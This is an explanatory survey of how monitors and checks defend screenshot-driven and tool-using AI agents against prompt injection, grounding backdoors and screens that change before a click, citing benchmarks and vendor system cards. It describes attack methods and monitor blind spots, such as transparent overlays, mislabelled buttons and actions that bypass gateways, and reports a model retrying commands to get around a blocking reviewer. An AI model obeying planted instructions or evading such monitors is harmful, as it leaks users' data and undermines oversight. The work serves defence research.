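Browsers and many desktop programs keep a list of the elements on the screen, with their names and positions. Without a second model, software could look up a click's coordinates in this list and block the click if the plan describes it as "Cancel" but the coordinates belong to "Pay". *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that judge other agents' work, includes a prompt instructing the judge not to guess generic screen positions unless they fall within an element on the current list. This instruction is meant to prevent careless clicks, not attacks.

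The lookup should work well on a trustworthy page. If a poisoned model chose a product photo instead of a button, the list would show an image at that position. But the page's author also writes the list, so a hostile site could list its payment button as "Cancel". Some programs draw their own controls and provide no useful list.

Another approach uses the screenshot to identify what is under the pointer. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, the critic, to do this. Their software draws a red cross at the proposed coordinates. The critic then identifies the element beneath it, predicts what the click will do, and approves or rejects the action. Earlier critics tended to rely on the agent's stated intention, so they could approve a sensible plan with the wrong coordinates. To reduce this reliance, Lee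 and colleagues hid the intention in 30% of the training examples. Without this step, success on phone tasks fell from 51.5% to 47.1%.

This check by itself raised the success rate on web tasks from 13.5% to 21.4% for an agent based on Qwen3-VL-32B, and from 30.0% to 35.1% for one based on Gemini 3 Flash. The critic also evaluates plans, so part of the gain may come from catching bad ones. The Qwen agent's time per step rose from 8.2 to 15.2 seconds.

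Lee and colleagues tested their critic on ordinary errors, not attacks. It is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the chosen icons misled a closely related version of that model on about a third of screens. The critic might still catch many of those clicks, because naming the element under a cross is easier than finding one element among several similar ones.

Liu and colleagues, who described the button swap, built a faster check. It crops the screenshot around the planned click and compares the crop with stored pictures of permitted and forbidden controls. It also compares the agent's written reasoning with stored descriptions of safe and dangerous intentions. Either comparison can block the click, and together they take about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

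In 1,040 simulated clicks on professional software, three-quarters of them wrong, the best combination caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. The false alarms would be a bigger problem in normal use, where most clicks are correct. If 2 in 100 clicks were wrong, the check would catch one or two of them but also block about 11 correct ones.

In a smaller test of 13 scenarios with realistic screens, the check blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. In one harmful case, the agent meant to click "Cancel" but the coordinates were on "Install Now", a mismatch that a plan-only monitor would miss. The other six harmful clicks were not mismatches, and the check blocked them because the button looked dangerous, whatever the agent had intended. The reasoning check can't help with a pure grounding attack, because the agent's reasoning is harmless.

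Requiring two grounding models to agree should work better against a backdoor than against the icons. Models without the backdoor chose the patch's position only 2% to 3% of the time in the basic grounding test, so a clean second model would nearly always disagree with a poisoned one. The second model would have to be unrelated to the first, or it might carry the same backdoor. The added icons misled models from different families at similar rates, so two models might well agree on the wrong icon. Yang and colleagues don't report how often two models clicked the same icon, which is needed to judge this check.

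Disagreement between the models would also stop many legitimate clicks if either were inaccurate. If they were right 71% and 79% of the time, at least one would be wrong on at least 29% of clicks. *Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026) describes a related method, aimed at improving accuracy, that pairs a model that proposes five possible positions with a visual critic. The critic judges the other model's suggestions instead of choosing a position independently.

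### Screens that change before the click

An agent may choose the right coordinates and still click the wrong button because the screen has changed since the screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between screenshot and click for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten tasks, the delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

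Xu then attacked the agent during this gap. In the most effective visible attack, a previously hidden window appeared over a "Place Order" button after the agent had taken its screenshot, and the window received the click in all 45 trials. The attacker in these tests could already run programs on the user's computer, which would allow plenty of other harm.

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the click and compares it with the earlier one, both around the target and across the whole screen. It also looks for suspicious new windows. The checks add less than a tenth of a second. The defence stopped all 180 trials of two attacks that visibly change the screen, but 90 of those trials used pop-ups that had never redirected a click even without it.

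When the attacker put a transparent layer over a web page, the screen looked the same, so the defence's comparison found nothing in 44 of 45 trials. Unrelated animation triggered the only alarm. Xu proposes also checking the page's structure but didn't build that check.

The defence raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials on a fairly still desktop, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. It blocks a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area have changed noticeably, so an online shop with a rotating banner could set it off constantly.

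Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the same problem in browsers, where the attacker needs to control only a page that the agent visits. The problem can also occur without an attacker, as when an advertisement that loads late on the Forbes homepage covers the link an agent is about to click. All ten open-source agents in the study failed in at least one kind of test with changing pages.

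Agents that clicked by coordinates were vulnerable when the layout shifted, but those that named an element in the page's code often weren't, because the action followed the element to its new position or failed if the element was gone. Naming the element didn't help when its meaning changed, such as when a ticket's price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy it for at most $600.

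Jiang and colleagues built a check that monitors the page's code and layout while the model is planning. If it records a relevant change before the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the vulnerable period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. The check can detect some changes that don't appear in a screenshot, but it works only on web pages, and a busy page could trigger many alerts.

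Neither way of rechecking the screen would stop VisualTrap or the added icons if they were there from the start. The screen would not change between the agent choosing its target and clicking, so the recheck would find no difference and the coordinates would still be wrong.

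## Monitors that check a tool call before it runs

A reference monitor is a component that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. The idea comes from operating systems, where a program must request access to a file and the system checks the program's permissions first.

A reference monitor works only if every tool call passes through it and it bases its decisions on information an attacker can't change, such as the user's original request or a developer's list of approved addresses. Web pages and the model's own explanation for a call don't qualify.

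Monitors differ mainly in the information they use. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the receipt for their new glasses in their inbox and email it to their accountant, Ana, at an address given in the request. An attacker's email in the inbox says that all receipts must now go to a different address. The agent complies and writes a call to `send_email` with the attacker's address and the receipt, which shows the user's home address.

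### Rules that the developer writes in advance

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a two-layer monitor on OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use email, chat, files and the web. The first layer searches text for suspicious patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. The second layer applies fixed rules to each proposed call and either allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The decision depends on the tool's name, its arguments, any warnings from the first layer, and whether the session has already taken in untrusted content.

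The planted line about receipts sounds like ordinary office policy, so the first layer would probably miss it. The second layer would receive the attacker's address, and if someone had written a rule about emailing new recipients, the user would have to approve the email. Otherwise, the email might well go out.

The test set contains 169 attacks on a real virtual machine with live test accounts, including a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Without the monitor, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 29.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhao and colleagues tested the monitor only with GPT-5.3-Codex, where it cut the success rate from 27.2% to zero.

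The researchers had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources under attack, and they say the result is not evidence of general protection. Calls held for review also count as stopped in the zero result, although a person might have approved some of them. On 123 harmless tasks, the monitor blocked one of 899 calls and held eight for review. That interruption rate is low, but many of the tools in those tasks weren't covered by the seven rules.

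Without a monitor, all 15 attacks through group chats worked on all five models. This was at least partly because OpenClaw passed messages from other chat members to the model under the same label as the user's own. A monitor that relied on this label to identify the user's request would also have mistaken those messages for the user's.

### Rules drawn from the user's request

Rules for a whole deployment have to be loose enough to allow every task. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write a new set of rules for each task, before it calls any tool or reads any outside content. The rules list permitted and forbidden commands, files and network destinations. The user can edit and confirm them, but a fixed set of basic rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials, always takes priority. If a call matches neither list, the software asks the user.

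In the receipt example, the rules might permit the email tool and the domain of Ana's address (the part after the @ sign). If the monitor checked the recipient's domain, an unfamiliar one would match neither list, and the user would have to decide. But if Ana and the attacker both used Gmail, the monitor couldn't distinguish their addresses by domain.

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard on OpenClaw with five models and compared it with Task Shield, which uses a model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the five models. A skill file is a package of instructions that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task.

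| Test set | Where the attack sits | No defence | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (84 cases) | Skill files | 34% | 25% | 8% |
| MCPTox (438 cases) | Tool descriptions | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| MCP Security Bench (280 cases) | Descriptions, arguments and results | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ChatInject (932 cases) | Web pages, emails and files | 1–3% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

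In these tests, the software refused every call that would have needed the user's approval. Under this setting, the agents kept 87.4% of their usefulness, measured by the number of harmless tasks they completed. Usefulness fell most in browsing, to 78.5%, because web tasks involve many unfamiliar sites. When the user could approve up to three calls per task, the agents kept 95.1% of their usefulness overall. The attack rates in the table don't apply to that setting, because a user who can approve calls can also approve a hostile one.

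The quality of ClawGuard's rules depends on the model that writes them. Zhao and colleagues also tested ClawGuard on suspicious skills from a public collection. With the weakest model, it stopped only about two-thirds of the attempts to steal data, gain extra privileges or take unauthorised actions.

### A second model that audits the call

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as the monitor, without showing it the untrusted content. The monitor makes three checks using the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a cleaned history of earlier calls with a short summary of each result.

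1. Is this tool suitable for the assistant's role?
2. Does the call serve the user's goal?
3. Do the arguments match the people and things that the user named?

The redirected receipt passes the first check and probably the second, because the user did ask for an email. It fails the third because the address isn't Ana's. The auditor then explains the problem to the agent, which rewrites the call once and runs it without a second audit.

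In one comparison, further rounds of checking and correction left the attack success rate unchanged at 1.7%, so skipping the second audit may add little risk. According to the paper's formula, the agent also rewrites the call from the cleaned history, which leaves out the hostile email. A summary that repeated the planted line would undo this protection.

The main test used GPT-4o, now an old model, as the agent in 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The strongest of seven attack styles succeeded 45.14% of the time without the auditor and 0.69% with it. The other six succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence, so they provide little evidence of how well the auditor works.

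When there was no attack, the agent completed 85% of its tasks with or without the auditor, but tasks took 41% longer with it. When Ying and colleagues changed the auditor to block bad calls without asking for new ones, the agent completed only 13% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 67% when it could correct them.

### Finding the text that caused a call

AgentVisor's auditor never reads the hostile email, whereas *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) looks for the passage that caused the call and has a model judge it.

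The search relies on attention weights, numbers inside a language model that indicate how strongly it draws on one token while processing another. Let A(l, h, i, j) be the weight from token j of the proposed call to token i of the outside text, in layer l and attention head h (one of several parallel units in a layer). The importance of token i is the average over all L layers, H heads and n tokens of the call:

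importance(i) = (1 / (L × H × n)) × Σ A(l, h, i, j).

The software finds the 10-token stretch with the highest average importance and keeps it, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It does this three times, so the judge reads at most 630 tokens instead of a whole inbox. The attention weights of closed models aren't available, so a small open model processes the same text instead.

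In the example, the search should find the planted line, which contains the same address as the call. The judge, another small model, then receives the passage, the user's request, the call and a list of rules. One rule defines an injection as outside text that takes control away from the original task, and another exempts instructions that the task needs. The judge would probably flag the line, and the software could stop the agent and warn the user.

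On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to at most 1%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 71%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate fell from 46–48% to 1%, and task completion fell from 62% to 58%. On WASP, a test of web agents, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 2% with no loss of usefulness.

On AgentDojo, a judge that read all the outside text did about as well as one that read only the passages selected by a search. The search helped more on some long documents. In one set of coding tasks, 10% of direct attacks succeeded when the judge read everything and 3% when it read only the selected passages.

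AgentWatcher checks whether the text contains an injection, not whether the call is harmful. In an example from the paper, the judge flagged a planted demand for money although the agent had only proposed to look up a date. An attacker could therefore stop an agent with text the agent would have ignored.

Each check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre chip, which would add almost seven minutes to a task with 50 calls. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking only calls that appear on a list of risky actions, so a fixed rule would decide when the judge runs.

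### Tracking where each value came from

Even when the tool and the recipient are legitimate, a call can be harmful if it includes information that should have stayed private. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Claws in Plain Sight* with an agent that had to prepare a product offer. The agent could read the customer's age, gender, income and occupation but wasn't supposed to pass them on. In a memo, the attacker claimed that the receiving service required these details.

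Across two DeepSeek and three Claude models, 60 of 120 test sessions produced a call containing at least one of the private values. Under the strictest written policy, which told the model to disregard memos of this kind, 8 of 30 sessions did. All eight came from Claude models, but with only six sessions per model at each policy level, this is weak evidence about which company's models are safer. The written policy, like the defensive prompts tested against other attacks, did not reliably prevent leaks.

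Dong and colleagues then built a monitor that tracks provenance, meaning the source of each piece of data. For each protected value d in a proposed call, the monitor evaluates

allow(s, d, p, r, f),

where s is the value's source, p the purpose of the task, r the destination and f the field that contains it. The developer sets the permissions and registers each tool's destination in advance. The model can't change either by claiming in an argument that a transfer is authorised.

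In the receipt example, this monitor would look for the user's home address in the email. If the developer had protected the address and hadn't allowed it in outgoing email, the monitor would block the call. It would also block the legitimate email to Ana unless it could distinguish her from other recipients. Registering a destination in advance works much better for a tool that always sends data to one service than for an email tool that can reach anyone.

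The monitor detects exact copies and a few transformations that the developer has registered. For example, if a registered transformation turns an income of $175,000 into the label "premium", the monitor can trace the label back to the income and block it too. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it misses arbitrary paraphrases. If the model described the house as the one opposite the town's only cinema, the monitor would not detect a match.

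In the available test, Dong and colleagues replayed prepared calls to a dummy tool, and the monitor blocked all 21 forbidden calls and passed all three permitted ones. This confirms that the code applies its rules correctly, but it does not measure how often attacks would succeed against a working agent. Three permitted calls are also too few to show much about how far the monitor reduces an agent's usefulness.

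### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted data

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a more thorough separation in 2025 with CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and describes how CaMeL works.

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools will run and how data will pass between them.
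2. A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools and can't send instructions to the planner.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

In the receipt example, the program would find the receipt and then email it to the address in the request. The planted line could make the quarantined model return the wrong text as the receipt, but it couldn't add another email or replace Ana's address.

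The labels matter when the program has to take a value from untrusted data. Suppose the user had asked the agent to send the receipt to the address in Ana's latest email. An attacker who forged that email could supply the address without changing the plan. According to Wang and colleagues, CaMeL's email policy requires recipients to come from the user, which would stop this. It also requires every recipient to have permission to read the contents, so even if Ana's email were genuine, sending the receipt would fail unless she counted as a permitted reader of it.

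*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, but gives no percentages. CaMeL does seem to reduce usefulness somewhat, since *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That paper studies CaMeL in systems where several agents work together.

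CaMeL works best when a planner can write out the whole task in advance. Zhao and colleagues, who built ClawGuard, consider CaMeL incompatible with open-ended agents that choose each call after seeing the result of the last. For example, an agent looking for the cause of a software fault can't choose the second file to open until it has read the first.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises writing the plans in Python. Features such as exceptions, which cause a program to jump to other code when an error occurs, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

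### Which actions reach the monitor

Even perfect rules for `send_email` won't stop an agent from sending email if it can run a script that contacts a mail server directly. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how many of an agent's actions runtime controls check at all. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can affect the world, including remote tool calls, background programs and scheduled jobs, and worked out which paths a control would check from each of several positions.

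| Position of the control | Paths it always checks | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 of 15 | The full request |
| Gateway for remote and local tool calls | 3 of 15 | The full request |
| Inside the agent's software | 5 of 15 | Arguments, and in some designs the tool's name and the session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 of 15 | File names and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

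Programs reach files and the network through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Five paths bypass every control above the kernel, even when a company combines those controls. They include a program that keeps running after its tool call has finished and a job that the agent schedules for later.

A control in the kernel has the opposite weakness. It can detect a connection to a mail server but can't identify which tool or session caused it. Permitting or forbidding all connections to the server doesn't solve the problem either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still cause the agent to send private data in a plausible message.

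Toyoda and colleagues tested their predictions by replaying 15 fixed actions through real controls while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. They didn't use a language model, so every run contained the same actions. A gateway combined with the agent's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, all of which took effect. Those eight included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections.

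ActPlane, a control in the kernel, missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the other eight actions. It missed the eighth, a network message, because it had no check for that type of traffic. It therefore covered far fewer than the 13 paths its position allows. These results suggest that the two kinds of control together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table comes from analysis rather than measurement. "Checked" means only that a control examined the action, and a badly written rule could still have allowed it. A company buying a monitor should still ask which paths it covers, because most of the products Toyoda and colleagues classified sit in the positions with narrow coverage.

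### What the formal proofs establish

Tests can't show that no attack will succeed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead proves theorems about agents combined with a monitor. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified the proofs, which are about 31,600 lines long.

The proofs need a definition of a secure agent that allows an attacker to learn some of the user's data. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to reveal when the user is free, even if the request comes from an attacker.

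Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys planted instructions. Take two runs in which the attacker supplies the same content but the user's secrets differ. If the attacker receives different messages in the two runs, the agent has leaked something that distinguishes the secrets:

Act₁ = Act₂, but Obs₁ ≠ Obs₂,

where Act is what the attacker supplied and Obs is what the attacker observed. The real agent is relatively secure if the imaginary agent could also leak the difference between any two secrets that the real agent leaks, perhaps in response to other content from the attacker.

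Suppose the user lets the assistant send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar then reveals nothing new, because the attacker could have got it by asking for a meeting. But if the instruction also tells the assistant to include a password reset code, the attacker learns something that no meeting request would have revealed.

The main theorem concerns a monitor that acts when the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently removing every tool that a planted instruction could call. Dongol proves that such an agent is relatively secure whatever its plan and whichever planted instructions the model obeys. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker can read arriving messages but can't learn anything from their timing.

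This protection can block legitimate tasks. The agent has to read the inbox before it can send Ana the receipt, so the monitor would take away the email tool before the agent could send it. The definition doesn't count this failure because the imaginary agent has the same monitor. A monitor that refused every call would also meet the definition, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

Approvals can keep the tool available, but their protection depends on what the user approves. If the user approves "one email", a planted instruction can use up that approval by sending private data before the planned email goes out. Approving the exact arguments allows only that message to leave. Dongol proves that this stricter approval is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, although their timing can still reveal whether the private data equals the approved text. The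 monitor by Dong and colleagues already ties each approval to a fingerprint of the complete call, so any change to the call cancels the approval.

Relative security also misses some leaks. Suppose an agent normally tells the attacker only whether a guess at a secret is correct, and an injection makes it send the whole secret. This still counts as secure under the definition, because a suitable guess could already distinguish any two possible secrets. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rules out this kind of leak.

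The theorems apply only if the real system satisfies seven assumptions.

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change a step.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- The attacker can't tell when the monitor refuses a call.
- The attacker can't observe the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
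- A new session erases everything that the model kept from untrusted content.
- The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't count as one.

*guardscope* calls the second assumption into question, since many actions never pass through a monitor. The theorems also don't cover poisoned tool descriptions, agents that choose each call as they go, or harmful actions that leak nothing. For example, an agent that bought the wrong glasses because of a planted instruction could still count as secure.

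### Fixed rules or learned judges

Supporters of fixed rules argue that the same call always gets the same answer, that a person can find out why it got that answer, and that an attacker can't use persuasive wording to get an exception. Rules also take almost no time to apply. Zhao and colleagues make a similar case for ClawGuard.

Wang and colleagues reply that rules about where data may go can't catch harmful content sent to a permitted destination. An attacker might leave Ana's address unchanged and get the agent to add a phishing advertisement to the email. CaMeL's email policy would allow this, whereas a judge could have a written rule against promoting products.

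Some of the attacks ClawGuard missed with GPT-5.4 support this objection. They came from skill files that biased the agent's work without causing a suspicious call. One file included an instruction to skip reviewing websites about sustainable energy and give them a high score. The agent could have followed it using only permitted commands, files and destinations.

A learned judge is also a language model, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the judge. AgentWatcher's judge has to read the planted instruction to recognise it. AgentVisor's auditor avoids most of this risk by not reading outside content, but has less information when the correct answer depends on that content.

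ClawGuard let through fewer attacks than Task Shield on all three of the harder test sets, but this isn't a clean test of rules against judges. ClawGuard's developers had to adapt Task Shield to OpenClaw themselves, and they refused every call that ClawGuard would have referred to the user. ClawGuard also uses a model to write its rules and a model-based check to inspect skill files. Attackers who adapt to a published defence do much better than static tests suggest, and Dongol cites work in which such attackers got past twelve recent defences.

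Fixed rules work best for limits that can be stated exactly, such as never sending a receipt to an address the user hasn't supplied or approved. A judge works better for questions that are hard to reduce to exact rules, such as whether an email to Ana looks like a receipt or an advertisement. The judge should be able to block calls that the rules allow but not override a rule that forbids a call. Otherwise, an attacker who fooled the judge could bypass the rules too.

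## Monitors for agents that work from screenshots

When an agent emails a receipt by calling `send_email`, a monitor can check the recipient, message and attachment together before the email is sent. An agent that does the same job on the screen opens a mail site, clicks "Compose", types the first letters of a name, clicks a suggested contact, attaches a file and clicks "Send". Any harm happens at the last click, which consists only of a pair of coordinates. To judge that click, a monitor has to work out what the button does and what the agent has already put in the form.

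Some of these actions are still easy to check. If the agent types a full address, software can compare it with the user's request, but if the agent clicks a suggested contact, the address may appear only as pixels.

Screenshots also don't record where their contents came from. CaMeL can track the source of each value in a tool call, but a screenshot of an inbox is one image containing the user's notes, a colleague's message and perhaps an attacker's email. Software can label the whole image untrusted, but a rule against using untrusted values would then stop the agent from using anything on the screen. A browser can identify which site supplied each part of a page, but usually not who wrote each review or email on that site.

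One workaround is to extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR) and give it to a detector built for text. This fails when the model can read words that OCR misses, such as InkJect's skewed text, or when an optimised image contains no words.

### SnapGuard

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang et al., 2026) describes a detector that receives only the screenshot, without the page's code or the user's request. It checks the image before the agent acts, using one visual signal and one text-based signal.

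The visual signal measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image. At each pixel, the software calculates the gradient g, which is large where the brightness changes abruptly. The score is the variance of g:

score = mean(g²) − (mean(g))².

A busy page has both flat areas and sharp edges, so its score is high. Du and colleagues observed that hostile images tend to be smoother, and their software flags any image that scores below 4,450. They chose the threshold so that this signal would flag at most 5% of harmless images. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, while two hostile ones scored 457 and 2,672.

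For the text signal, the software runs OCR twice, once on the original image and once after inverting its brightest pixels. If a page has pale grey text on white, the inversion changes only the white background, leaving pale text on black. The software then searches the extracted text for prompts to click something, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link and orders to override the task.

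Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 2,185 hostile and 948 harmless samples. They compared it with several other detectors, including GPT-4o prompted to look for attacks.

| Samples | Flagged by SnapGuard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements (EIA) | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| Posts by other users (WASP) | 71% | 92% |
| VPI-Bench, browser use | 82% | 89% |
| VPI-Bench, computer use | 81% | 93% |
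| Altered pixels on a web page (WebInject) | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product images, checked alone | 75% | 4% |
| Altered product images, within a screenshot | 13% | 0% |
| Harmless images, checked alone | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image and needed no graphics memory, while GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard also had a higher F1 score (0.75 against 0.71), which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine.

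SnapGuard's lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from the altered images. GPT-4o did at least as well on all five attacks that use words and never raised a false alarm. The F1 scores also apply to a test in which half the images are hostile. If one screenshot in 1,000 were hostile, SnapGuard would raise about 140 false alarms for every 1,000 screenshots and have roughly a two-thirds chance of catching the attack.

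SnapGuard caught 75% of altered product images when it received the image alone, but only 13% when the image was part of a screenshot. It also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, so flagging screenshots at random would have worked about as well. The visual score covers the whole screenshot, so one altered photo barely changes it.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the visual signal in general. If an ordinary page's detail was evenly spread, replacing a seventh of the page with a completely flat area would lower its score by at most a seventh, from 17,000 to about 14,600, which is still far above the threshold. The hostile examples that scored 457 and 2,672 were therefore probably plain images before the attack was added. Removing the visual signal cut the average detection rate from 66% to 49%, so the signal helped on these samples, but it may partly have detected differences between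 the pages in the two collections. Testing the same pages with and without an attack would show whether it did.

Detectors built for text did much worse. Du and colleagues first extracted the text with an OCR model, which took almost 79 seconds per screenshot. The best of five text detectors then caught 29% of attacks on average, and the others caught at most 7%. Du and colleagues attribute this to the many attacks that hide their instructions or don't state them explicitly. That doesn't explain why the best text detector missed every pop-up, since pop-ups contain readable words and GPT-4o caught most of them from the image. Perhaps a pop-up's text looks like any other button label without the image.

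Nobody tested SnapGuard against images designed to evade it. An attacker who knew its two signals could try a page with more visual detail and different wording. The eight attacks also didn't include image patches that make a model write a whole command, harmless icons that attract clicks, or screens that change just before a click. Because SnapGuard doesn't receive the user's request, it can't check whether "Click here to sign in" is part of the task.

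### OpenAI's Operator and its successors

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent, since replaced, that read screenshots and operated a browser. The system card for a later version, which ran on the o3 model, describes a monitor that received the current screenshot and paused the agent if it detected suspicious activity. Users also had to confirm final actions, and a "Watch Mode" applied on high-risk sites such as email.

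According to *AI Agents Need Guardrails*, OpenAI found that injections succeeded against the original Operator in 62% of a set of test scenarios without mitigations and 23% with them. These figures seem to measure the agent's own resistance, because the article presents the monitor as an additional layer. OpenAI tuned the monitor for high recall, according to the article, so that it would catch as many attacks as possible even if it raised more false alarms. Pausing the task suits such a monitor because a false alarm then causes a short delay instead of ending the task.

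A monitor that receives the screenshot can work out what a click will do, but it also receives the attacker's content. If the monitor's model is similar to the agent's, an altered image might mislead both. The monitor also has to run often enough, because models such as GPT-6 Astra can write scripts to operate the interface, and a script like that could change a page several times between two screenshots.

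Later agents could also act outside a browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that combined Operator's visual browser with a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. A monitor that examined only screenshots would have missed much of what this agent could do.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring OpenAI's newer model for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools. OpenAI also gives the agent a confirmation policy, which contains instructions on when to stop and ask the user. It tested the policy in workplace applications where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes more likely.

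| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a lot but the newer one only slightly. These tests measured the agent's mistakes, not its resistance to planted instructions. The agent decides when the policy applies, so an attacker who gets it to treat a payment as routine may also keep it from asking first.

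A separate monitor avoids this problem only if the agent can't get around it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a second model that reviews certain commands and can block them. In a test that began just after it had blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

### Google's critic and site limits

For Gemini's agent in Chrome, Google built a monitor called the User Alignment Critic, which doesn't receive the page (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). This separate Gemini model checks each action after the planning model proposes it and before the browser carries it out. The critic compares metadata about the action with the user's goal and can veto the action. If it does, the planner receives feedback and tries again, or returns control to the user after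 repeated failures.

A hostile page can't instruct the critic directly, but the critic also has no way to check facts on the page. Suppose a planted review persuades the agent to buy a $300 pair of glasses when the user wanted the cheapest. Adding glasses to the basket fits the request, so the critic would need the other prices to detect the mistake.

Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contains. A click's coordinates would reveal almost nothing, so the metadata presumably includes some description of the button. If that description comes from the page, a hostile site could mislabel its payment button. Google Cloud later wrote that the critic vetoes a hijacked action instantly, but this can only be true if the metadata reveals the hijacking.

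Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. A gating function, which doesn't receive web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome would keep content from all other sites from the model, including ads that those sites supply to a permitted page. Google's first version had only the second list.

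*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* shows why such limits matter. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent with access to both can carry the data across. University of Washington researchers demonstrated this theft on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for it, assuming an injection succeeded.

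Limits on which sites an agent can use don't separate people who use the same site. A hostile review appears on the same shop's site as the glasses, and an attacker's email is in the same mail service as the user's private messages. An agent allowed to write emails in that service could forward a private message to the attacker without leaving the site.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. The agent tries to pause before it buys something or sends a message. A classifier checks every page for injections while the planner is working, and can block actions based on a page it has flagged. Parker gives no attack success rate or false-alarm rate for any of these protections.

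### Anthropic's probes and auto mode

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes injection probes that inspect tool results, such as screenshots and page text, before the model acts on them. In auto mode, a separate classifier also blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, including browser actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Anthropic tested the probes against Shade, the security company Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks over many attempts. Shade had 200 attempts in each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models with thinking switched on.

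| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, with probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 2.50% | 1.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 0.18% | 0.18% |

For these models, the probes cut successful attacks by at least three-quarters in coding but by less than a quarter in computer use. This fits the idea that injections are harder to detect on a screen than in text. The evidence is limited because there were only 14 computer-use scenarios and very few attacks succeeded against two of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking switched off was an exception, as the probes cut the success rate of computer-use attacks against it from 4.86% to 1.04%.

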